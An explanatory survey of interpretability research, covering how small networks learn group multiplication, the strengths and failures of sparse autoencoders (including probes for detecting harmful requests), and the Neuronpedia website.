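Chughtai and colleagues' evidence came mainly from one network trained on S5. Two patterns, the traces for the standard and sign representations, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its logits. Replacing the logits with a combination of these two patterns reduced the test loss by 70%. The weights that read the inputs used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, which correspond to the 16 entries of a standard representation matrix and the single entry of the sign representation. They could also extract the matrix ρ(ab) from the neurons' outputs.

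When they then removed the part of those outputs that matched ρ(ab) in the standard representation, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, higher than the 4.79 expected from guessing uniformly among the 120 answers. Removing the parts that matched only ρ(a) or ρ(b) made no difference. They found similar patterns in networks of two designs trained on seven groups, although the representations the networks used varied with the random seed.

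The explanation was weakest at the middle step, the multiplication. The product ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons, much less than the separate inputs did. Chughtai and colleagues worked through the multiplication explicitly for one-dimensional representations but did not fully show how the ReLU multiplies larger matrices.

### Cosets

All four researchers on the second study list EleutherAI as an affiliation. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of permutations of six objects. Their first clue was a histogram of one neuron's values, which showed only a few distinct values across all the permutations. The permutations that shared a value formed cosets.

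A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For three objects, the permutations that leave C last, ABC and BAC, form a subgroup. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same element gives a coset. Doing *b* before each of these two gives CBA and BCA, the arrangements that end in A. Doing *b* after each of them gives CBA and CAB, the arrangements that begin with C.

A neuron can use such sets to test whether A ends up last. It only needs to know where *b* puts A and which position *a* then moves to the end. Suppose it gives positions 1, 2 and 3 the values −2, 0 and 2. It adds the value of the position that *a* moves to the end and subtracts the value of the position where *b* puts A. These are the possible sums:

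| | *a* moves position 1 to the end | *a* moves position 2 to the end | *a* moves position 3 to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* puts A in position 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| *b* puts A in position 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| *b* puts A in position 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when A ends up last. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but a second neuron with all signs reversed can recover them. If either neuron is active, A is not last, and the network can favour the other answers. Nine tests of this kind, one for each object and position, are enough to identify any arrangement of three objects. S5 needs 25. The networks also used other subgroups, in proportions that varied between networks.

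To find each neuron's subgroup, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6. For each one they calculated

C = (sum of the variances within each coset) / (overall variance)

C is zero if the neuron's value is constant within every coset. More than 99.2% of neurons had a C below 1 for some subgroup, and C was usually below one millionth. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S5. Accuracy fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

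Stander and colleagues also made targeted changes that the coset account predicts should either break the network or leave it working. For example, reversing the sign of one input should stop the sums from cancelling, but reversing both should not. The S5 column in this table gives their results:

| Change | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
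| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The last column comes from Wu and colleagues, who repeated the tests on numbers that wrap around at 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so the network cannot be using the coset method. Yet every change had an effect in the same direction as in the original tests. Passing these tests is therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them would have counted heavily against it.

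### The disagreement

Stander and colleagues could not find the matrices or their multiplication in the network, except for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They did find that the logits followed the trace, which they explained by the counting of shared cosets. In the example with three objects, the trace for a candidate is the number of positions in which it agrees with BCA. Each agreement, such as "A is last", defines a coset that contains both the candidate and BCA. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the same scores as one that multiplies matrices and takes the trace.

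They argued that the two methods are still different. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, and many subgroups involve several of these. Neurons that tested for the same coset also had similar effects on the logits, with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with close to zero for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type.

The dispute seems to have been friendly. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions throughout the project, and Nanda for telling them not to worry about offending him.

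### A shared list of values

The neuron in the table above fits both descriptions. With ρ(a) as a 3 × 3 matrix, the number it assigns to *a* is

l(a) = (0 0 1) · ρ(a) · (−2, 0, 2)ᵀ

where ᵀ turns the list into a column. The row vector selects the last row of the matrix, which shows the position that *a* moves to the end. The list then supplies that position's value. The result is a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. It is also the same for every *a* that moves the same position to the end, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found.

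Wu and colleagues proved that any neuron with both properties must have this form. It involves a ρ-set, their name for a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange. For three objects, these vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. For the standard representation of S5, they are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

The main advance was to explain how the neurons work together. For each ρ-set, the network computes approximately

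logit(c) = −Σ_{s,t} sᵀρ(c)t · ReLU[sᵀρ(a)v − vᵀρ(b)t]

Here *s* and *t* each run through the whole ρ-set, so there is at least one neuron for every pair. The list of values *v* is the same for all of them. With three objects, *s* stands for a position and *t* for an object, and each neuron penalises candidates that have object *t* in position *s*. With *v* = (−2, 0, 2) and the same *a* and *b* as before, the total penalties are:

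| Candidate | BCA | ACB | CBA | ABC | BAC | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The network penalizes every candidate answer except the right one. For each candidate, each position contributes the difference between two values, one determined by *a* and the other by *b*. Across the three positions, the values from *a* and the values from *b* are both −2, 0 and 2 in some order, so the differences add up to zero. For the right answer, every difference is zero. A wrong answer must have at least one positive difference, which passes through the ReLU as a penalty. If each neuron had its own list of values, all the differences for a wrong answer could be negative, and the ReLU would remove them. The coset account does not require a shared list, and Wu and colleagues object that it allows too many possible values.

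S5 has two four-dimensional representations, and Chughtai and colleagues could not explain why networks learned the standard one much more often. The unified account explains this by the number of neurons each one needs. The standard representation's smallest ρ-set has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the other's has ten and needs 100.

### How much accuracy each account guarantees

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross and others had first used on models that find the largest number in a list. Gross also advised this project. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far its logit for the right answer exceeds the others. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer's lead is larger than this limit,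 the real network must also be right.

In the unified account, the score of *c* depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when *c* is the right answer. Checking the idealised network on one pair of permutations therefore covers all 14,400. These are the results for 100 networks trained on S5:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% |
| Coset account | 0% |
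| Unified account, all networks | 50.4% |
| Unified account, only the 55% that fit it | 91.7% |

Wu and colleagues did not build such a program for the matrix account, so they tested only two of the three explanations this way. The 0% for cosets doesn't mean the coset account is false, because Wu and colleagues concede some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They also tried networks without the added constant, which is not part of the coset account, and still got no guarantee.

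About half the networks had a guarantee near 100% and the rest had none, which gives the average of 50.4%. The 91.7% leaves out networks in which Wu and colleagues found a departure from their account, so 50.4% is a better measure of how much they understood overall. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running the network on every pair. That time excludes finding the explanation, which took several attempts for each network.

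The other 45% of the networks remain only partly explained. In some, the list *v* differed between neurons. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, so training may have stopped at a poor solution. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, but they couldn't prove it. The explanation did not fit 48% of the networks for the permutations of four objects and 78% of those for A5, the group of even permutations of five objects. Wu and colleagues had only preliminary results for groups whose representations need complex numbers.

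All 100 networks matched both earlier descriptions of individual neurons. The patterns that the first two studies found therefore hold more widely than the unified account, though neither study fully explained how the neurons produce an answer.

### Why a language model would be harder

The first two papers passed peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning, the first in 2023 and the second in 2024. The 2023 reviewers could hardly have noticed the conflict, since the second explanation did not exist yet. Chughtai and colleagues had released their code and fully described the task and training, so others could train the same kind of network and look for a different explanation. Stander and colleagues also released their code. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, cite the dispute to argue for a system of continuous review.

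The work was also affordable for people outside large laboratories. Stander and colleagues trained an S5 network in about eight hours on a consumer graphics card, with computing time donated by a cloud company. Of the four researchers on the third study, three list themselves as independent and two were supported by grants. Part of that research took place in the MATS programme.

Stander and colleagues found their project difficult even with all these advantages, and a language model offers few of them. Anyone can run the group network on all 14,400 inputs, but GPT-2's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion texts of just two tokens. Every product in a group has one right answer, while a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways. The researchers could also search a complete list of subgroups, but nobody has such a list of the concepts a language model might use.

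Wu and colleagues could also choose a group for which the coset account had to be false and check whether it failed their tests. A similar check is hard to construct for a language model, because researchers rarely know in advance that a proposed mechanism is impossible. Much of the evidence for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small comes from interventions, and the results on addition modulo 53 show that interventions can have the predicted effects even when the explanation being tested is wrong.

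## Open sparse autoencoders

Researchers have no ready-made list of a language model's concepts like the one they had of a group's subgroups. To produce one, they can train a sparse autoencoder, a small network, on the model's activations. Since 2023, individuals and companies have published many trained autoencoders, so people can study a model's features without paying to train their own. By 2025, some of the method's main supporters thought the field had invested too much in it.

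### How the method works

Single neurons are a poor guide to a model's concepts because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, and one neuron takes part in several features. Features interfere with each other when they are active together, so superposition only helps a model if most features are inactive most of the time.

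A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that can rebuild each activation from a few features at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Their encoder turns an activation x into one coefficient per feature, and the decoder adds up the feature directions in those proportions:

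c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

The rows of the matrix M are the feature directions f₁, f₂ and so on, and b is a list of learned offsets. Training adjusts M and b to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant α. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

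Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the model uses three directions: (0, 1) for apostrophes, (0.8, −0.6) for legal terms and (−0.8, −0.6) for the number 5. All three properties affect the second number, so it is hard to interpret by itself. A legal term with strength 5 gives x = (4, −3). If the autoencoder has learned these directions and b is zero, Mx is (−3, 5, −1.4). The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves only the coefficient for legal terms.

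This table compares several possible sets of coefficients for the same activation, with α = 0.1:

| Coefficients | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5, 0) | (4, −3) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1.2, 6, 1) | (4, −3) | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| (0, 4.95, 0) | (3.96, −2.97) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The first two rows both reconstruct the input perfectly, but the one that uses a single feature has a lower penalty. The third row has the lowest loss even though its coefficient is slightly too small, a known side effect of the penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several later designs that change how the autoencoder chooses its features. "TopK" autoencoders, for instance, keep a fixed number of coefficients for each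 input.

The example also shows why features should rarely be active together. A legal term and an apostrophe, each with strength 5, add up to (4, 2). The encoder then gives each a coefficient of only 2, so the reconstruction is (1.6, 0.8).

### An open replication

Olshausen and Field used the mathematical idea behind sparse autoencoders in 1997 to study the visual cortex. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried a simple autoencoder on artificial activations built from known features, and it recovered those features. The autoencoder had trouble with real models, and Conjecture kept the code private.

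In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs rewrote the experiment, with Sharkey answering their questions, and published their code on GitHub for others to test and extend. Their post, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, mentions two other replications, by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai, and invites readers to get in touch.

A few weeks later they moved on to a small transformer of their own, described in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*. The true features of a real model aren't known, so they trained autoencoders of different sizes and checked whether these found the same features, by looking for the direction in a larger autoencoder most similar to each feature. Most features in the 512-feature autoencoder had a nearly identical counterpart. Most in the 2,048-feature autoencoder had none in the next larger one, which had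 4,096 features, although many of the unmatched features were never active.

In a simulation for the post, Robert Huben, an AI safety blogger, found that the unmatched features were about as similar to their nearest neighbours as random vectors would be. The replication also traced some diagonal lines in Conjecture's plots to code that divided the sparsity penalty by the number of features. The lines disappeared without that step. In the same month, Huben published an explanation of Conjecture's method and a post on the two groups of features.

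Cunningham and Riggs invited anyone who wanted to contribute to join a discussion thread on EleutherAI's server. They also asked for a few thousand dollars to have a language model describe and score hundreds of features, at about 20 cents per query. By September, Huben, Sharkey and Aidan Ewart were co-authors of the paper on Pythia. OpenAI donated model credits, and a cloud company provided computing time through EleutherAI. Riggs and Huben had personal grants, and Cunningham took part in MATS. The MATS website lists 1,062 citations of the paper.

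Cunningham and colleagues found that the language model's descriptions predicted their features' activations better than those of neurons, random directions or principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation. The advantage was large in early layers and small in the last one. They also used the indirect-object task to test whether the features affect the model's output. They ran the model on two sentences with different names and replaced the coefficients of selected features:

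x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here c̄ⱼ is a feature's coefficient in the other sentence. This edit adds only the change in the selected features and keeps the part of x that the autoencoder can't reconstruct. In one layer of the larger Pythia model, it took edits to fewer features than principal components to bring the output equally close to the output for the other sentence.

The autoencoders missed a substantial amount of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer of the 70-million-parameter model with its reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 25 equally likely tokens. An explanation based only on the features would therefore describe a noticeably worse model.

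Anthropic published its own study of the method that same year, *Towards Monosemanticity*. The open project had far fewer resources, but a training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

### Autoencoders for GPT-2 Small

In February 2024 Joseph Bloom released 12 autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, one per layer, with about 25,000 features each. He trained them in the MATS programme, with Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors and funding from Manifund's donors and Lightspeed Grants. His post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, came with the training code, a tutorial for TransformerLens and project ideas for beginners.

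Bloom had recently needed about 20 hours, and perhaps $10 of computing time, to train an autoencoder with 50,000 features. He could train one in three hours by using fewer features and less training data, and by following advice Anthropic had published. At the same hourly price, training all 12 would cost about $18, not counting failed attempts.

On average, 12 features per token were active in the first layer and 71 in the tenth. Replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction raised GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57. Another reader, Georg Lang, pointed out one reason more features were active later in the model. Activations get larger from layer to layer, and Bloom had used the same α throughout, so the penalty mattered less in later layers.

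Within a day of publication, someone found a bug in the code that affected "ghost gradients", a technique that pushes unused features towards whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Bloom had credited this technique with the small number of unused features. After further experiments, he concluded that it had not been working as intended and that choosing a smaller autoencoder had probably hidden the problem. The autoencoders were still quite good, so he left them online and corrected the post.

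Bloom and David Chanin maintain the library SAELens, which downloads published autoencoders, trains new ones and produces dashboards that summarise what activates each feature. Users can ask for help on a public Slack.

Other groups also trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, by researchers from Bloom's MATS cohort, describes a set trained on the outputs of attention layers. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists sets from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in May 2024 and from OpenAI in June. With these sets, researchers could compare several ways of training autoencoders on a model they already knew well.

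### Larger releases from companies

GPT-2 Small took little compute to study but was far less capable than the models people were using by then. Research on larger models had mostly covered a single layer, and much of it used models that outsiders could not download. Google DeepMind (2024) addressed both problems in July with Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of autoencoders for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The research group OpenMOSS released Llama Scope for Meta's Llama family.

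Someone with a small grant could not have afforded to produce these collections. They also matched one of the two main goals that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named in an earlier progress update, which was to scale autoencoders to larger models.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). It also includes transcoders, which describe what a component does by predicting its output from its input, whereas an autoencoder describes a single activation. Some of its networks span several layers, so researchers can trace how features in one layer affect features in another.

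Community software is still useful for working with these releases. The Hugging Face page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* shows how to load the autoencoders with SAELens, and its example code uses the identifier of Bloom's set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small.

Individuals still publish autoencoders for small models. *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, from a personal account on Hugging Face, has an 18,432-feature autoencoder for each of the model's 30 layers. But for models with billions of parameters, most people depend on releases from companies or large research groups.

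### Missing and unstable features

A feature can be inactive even when the property it stands for is present. Suppose a model represents "begins with L" and "lion" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "lion" activates both with strength 1. An autoencoder can represent the word with one feature for each direction, using two coefficients of 1 and incurring a penalty of 2α. It can also learn a "lion" feature that points halfway between the two directions. A single coefficient of √2 then gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41α, and the "begins with L" feature stays inactive.

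Training therefore favours an "L" feature that is active for "lemon" and "letter" but not for "lion". Chanin, Bloom and four colleagues studied this problem, which they call feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption* (2024). A feature used as an alarm may fail to activate in the cases that a more specific feature has absorbed. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent.

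Absorption may be partly fixable. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which contain smaller sets of features nested inside larger ones. The smaller sets have to reconstruct activations without the more specialised features, which reduces the benefit of splitting up a general feature. Researchers at Google DeepMind, who were otherwise pessimistic about autoencoders, thought this small change had reduced absorption substantially.

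It is harder to know whether a single correct list of features exists. Cunningham and Riggs had already found that many features in their larger sets had no counterpart in another set. A later paper states its main finding in its title, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If two runs differ only in their random starting values, at least some of the differences between their features must come from the training.

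An autoencoder's results also depend on its settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment by Chen and colleagues on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Researchers don't know the right number in advance for a real language model. Cunningham and colleagues tried many values of α and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no value that stood out as correct. They took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is the right one.

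The lack of a unique list of features is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove that a model has no dangerous features. It matters less for exploration, because a feature that appears in only one of several runs can still lead a researcher to a pattern in the data, which they can then test in other ways. Finding the same feature in every run does not by itself show what the feature means.

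### Tests with random networks

An explanation method should give worse results on a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on language models with random parameters. In several settings, these autoencoders had average scores similar to those of autoencoders built for trained models.

Features from a trained model can still be meaningful. But even a random network preserves some information about its input, as the probes on the untrained Othello-GPT showed. An autoencoder can find features for particular words in such a network, and a language model can describe them correctly. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore conclude that the scores used in this test may not distinguish what a model has learned from structure that was there before training. A high score is weak evidence about a model's computation unless researchers also report the score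 for a random network.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead made parts of the autoencoder random. Together, these controls can help researchers tell whether an apparent success comes from the language model, the autoencoder or the way they score the features.

### Comparison with simple probes

Researchers often have labelled examples of the property they are looking for, and can then train an ordinary probe on the activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared such probes with ones that use only the coefficients of an autoencoder's features. They focused on difficult conditions, where they expected the features to help.

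The features did not consistently improve the results. They first seemed useful for finding misleading patterns and mistakes in datasets, but simpler methods worked about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers call these results substantially more negative than those in their earlier post. They had wanted autoencoders to win, but the apparent advantage repeatedly disappeared when they worked harder on the simple method.

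*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also discusses earlier successes. Marks and colleagues used features to find and remove bias in a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), and outperformed other methods when labelled data was scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues considered these results promising, but each came from a single detailed example, and the quality of the comparisons varied.

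Some later classification results were more favourable. Gallifant and colleagues reported good results with features from Gemma models, but compared them with probes that read only the last token's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the features' apparent advantage shrank when the ordinary probe could combine information from all tokens, which is a good reason to distrust any comparison with a weak probe. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the difference in probes can't fully explain the disagreement because the two studies also differed in other ways.

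### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from its own work on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including disguised ones. They expected autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar prompts, since a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

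They used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Some of the harmless prompts only looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. They also tested whether the probes still worked in unfamiliar cases, using another 3,850 prompts from different datasets and with new jailbreaks.

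| Probe | Training prompts | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit them | Much worse |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Fitted them well | Clearly worse than the ordinary probe |

The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope and were not trained on the model's own chat responses. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary linear probe also did worse on new prompts when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder must have lost some information that the probe needed.

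The features did help the team clean its data, by showing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. A probe could have used this difference as a shortcut. Removing it made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the ordinary probe also benefited from the cleaner data. But Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the problem in other ways, given more time.

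Smith and colleagues don't know why the autoencoders did badly. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, with the probe combining many others, or it may have one that the autoencoders failed to learn. A single task can't show that the method is useless, and they did not claim that it does. They gave less priority to basic research on autoencoders because their result agreed with several other negative ones, and because they had expected a major advance to produce clear successes more easily.

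### Steering and shared benchmarks

Researchers also use features to steer a model, usually by increasing a feature's coefficient to make a topic or style more likely. AxBench, a comparison of steering methods, reports in its subtitle that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. A reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, makes the opposite claim.

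Lamsiyah and colleagues also report a comparison by Gurgurov and colleagues, who tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. They took the difference between average activations on two sets of texts and added it to the model. The method scored 84.5 when they calculated the difference from the original activations and 42.3 when they used the autoencoder's coefficients. The two versions used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

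Successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses the edited direction. Makelov and colleagues showed how an edit can mislead. Suppose one part of a direction carries information about a concept but has no effect on the output, while another part affects the output but is normally inactive. Patching along the combined direction passes information from the first part to the second and changes the answer through a route the model would never have used by itself.

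These disagreements are hard to resolve if every group chooses its own tasks and measures. SAEBench, a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, provides a shared set of tests. One test comes from a study by Farrell and colleagues on removing dangerous knowledge from a model. In earlier work on board games, Karvonen, SAEBench's first author, had scored features against a known list. He could not do this for SAEBench, so it measures how useful features are for particular tasks.

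Smith and colleagues point out that a common interpretability score averages over features and ignores how often each is active. Suppose an autoencoder has 99 clear features that are each active on one token in a thousand, and one confusing feature that is active on half of all tokens. The average makes the autoencoder look 99% interpretable, but the confusing feature accounts for more than 80% of the activity. Smith and colleagues tried weighting each feature by how often it is active instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the reliability of these benchmarks more broadly.

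Much of the criticism came from people who had published autoencoders or maintained the software for them, including Karvonen, Bloom and Chanin. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on DeepMind's releases and contributed to both probing studies. DeepMind's test on harmful requests depended on Gemma Scope, which is public, but also used an internal dataset that outsiders can't access. Korznikov and colleagues ran their random controls with no funding beyond their institutions' support.

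### What people use autoencoders for now

All six researchers who wrote the technical paper on Gemma Scope 2 had also signed DeepMind's negative report nine months earlier. The release is compatible with that report, in which they recommended keeping autoencoders for investigating strange behaviour in models. In the paper, they describe the release as a response to a surge of work that uses autoencoders to study circuits and multi-step behaviour.

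Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a similar defence in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They accept that autoencoders may be a poor choice when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. But a probe needs labelled examples, which researchers can't provide for a concept they haven't thought of. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it can suggest such concepts. Peng and colleagues see uses for this in auditing AI systems and in the social and health sciences.

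This explains why a method can do badly at detecting harmful requests and still reveal an unexpected formatting difference in the same data. It also makes the method harder to test, because there is no simple way to score useful unexpected findings. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal similar problems in datasets, so a discovery made with an autoencoder doesn't by itself show that the autoencoder was necessary.

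*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes a change to how sparse autoencoders are trained, and *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) examines what determines which features an autoencoder finds. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when predicting a known property, and trying a direction in the original activations before using autoencoder features to steer a model. They consider an autoencoder more worthwhile when researchers can reuse its features for many questions, which is easier when someone else has already trained and published it.

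## Neuronpedia, a public website for model internals

A published sparse autoencoder is a file of parameters, so anyone who downloads it still needs code and a suitable computer to find out what its features respond to. Neuronpedia is a free website where people can look this up in a browser and try features out on their own text. In October 2026, Neuronpedia offered more than 50 million searchable features and over five terabytes of data on about 40 models.

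### From a game to a research tool

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in summer 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he combined data from Nanda's Neuroscope with data and code from OpenAI. William Saunders, one of the OpenAI researchers who worked on that code, advised him informally.

Lin soon turned the reference into a game with pixel art, a leaderboard and an item shop. Players saw texts that activated a neuron, wrote down what the texts had in common and received a score. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and Lin reports that half scored higher than GPT-4's.

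Each score cost about 24 cents. Lin at first paid this himself, so he limited how many explanations people could submit per day. Nanda tried an early version and warned that many neurons mean several different things. Hoagy Cunningham suggested features from sparse autoencoders as an alternative, and Lin later added about 3,000 of them.

By early 2024 Lin had concluded that the game served only one part of one research question. He closed it and began building tools for researchers, with direction from Joseph Bloom, who had just released his autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. In March 2025 Lin published the site's code and more than four terabytes of data, including over 50 million explanations. Until then, every new collaboration had required time from his small team. With the code public, researchers could add the technical parts of their projects themselves.

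### How an explanation gets its score

The game used a method from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 describes a neuron after seeing some texts and the neuron's activations on them. A model then uses only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

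Suppose a neuron responds to "cat" only after a colour. This table gives the activations on the word "cat" in three short texts of four tokens each:

| Text | Real activation | Predicted from "the word cat" | Predicted from "cat after a colour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The black cat slept | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A white cat ran | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| My cat ran off | 0 | 10 | 0 |

On all other tokens, the real and predicted activations are zero. With only the first two texts, both descriptions score 1. Adding the third lowers the score of "the word cat" to 0.77, while the more exact description still scores 1. A test that mostly uses texts on which the neuron is strongly active will therefore fail to detect descriptions that are too broad. Lin saw this in the game, where "the word cat" often scored higher than a description that mentioned the colour.

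EleutherAI makes the same criticism and tried a different test, called detection, in which a model classifies whole passages by whether they contain the feature. This task is easier, so smaller and faster models can do it, and researchers can test many more passages. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied automated explanation on a much larger scale and made the explanations public.

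A description can match a neuron's activity on every text without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI's announcement of the original method gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron could be causing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring explanation may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes only a correlation.

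OpenAI explained 307,200 GPT-2 neurons, but only a little over 1,000, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored highly (at least 0.8). It had also found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than humans', so the success of Lin's players is not surprising. Their scores show that many of them predicted activations better than GPT-4 did, but a broad description could also win this way.

### Feature pages, tests and steering

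A feature's page shows the texts that activate it most, the tokens whose logits it raises most, and how often it is active. The page usually also includes an automated explanation of the feature. Neuronpedia still offers OpenAI's explanation method, which Lin has adapted for newer models.

A box on the page lets visitors test the feature on new text. In an early demonstration, Lin and Bloom tested a GPT-2 Small feature that seemed to represent Star Wars. They entered a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and the feature was active on both names. This supports the explanation, but a sentence about characters from other films would be a harder test because it could show that the feature covers more than Star Wars.

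Visitors can also search in the other direction, by entering a sentence to find the features that respond most strongly to it. To see whether a feature affects the output, they can steer a model by strengthening or weakening the feature and compare the new answer with the original.

Every feature on Neuronpedia has its own web address. When Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski released transcoders for GPT-2 Small, Lin told them he had put one layer online as about 22,000 pages, each with a box for testing the feature (*All of Johnny Lin's Comments + Replies*). A researcher who claims in a forum post that a feature stands for legal terms can link to its page, where readers can try a counterexample within seconds. Since March 2024, researchers have also been able to use the site from their own code.

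### The circuit tracer

A feature page describes one feature, while circuit tracing is a way to find out how features affect each other as a model answers a prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced a free library for circuit tracing and a version on Neuronpedia that needs no code. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web version.

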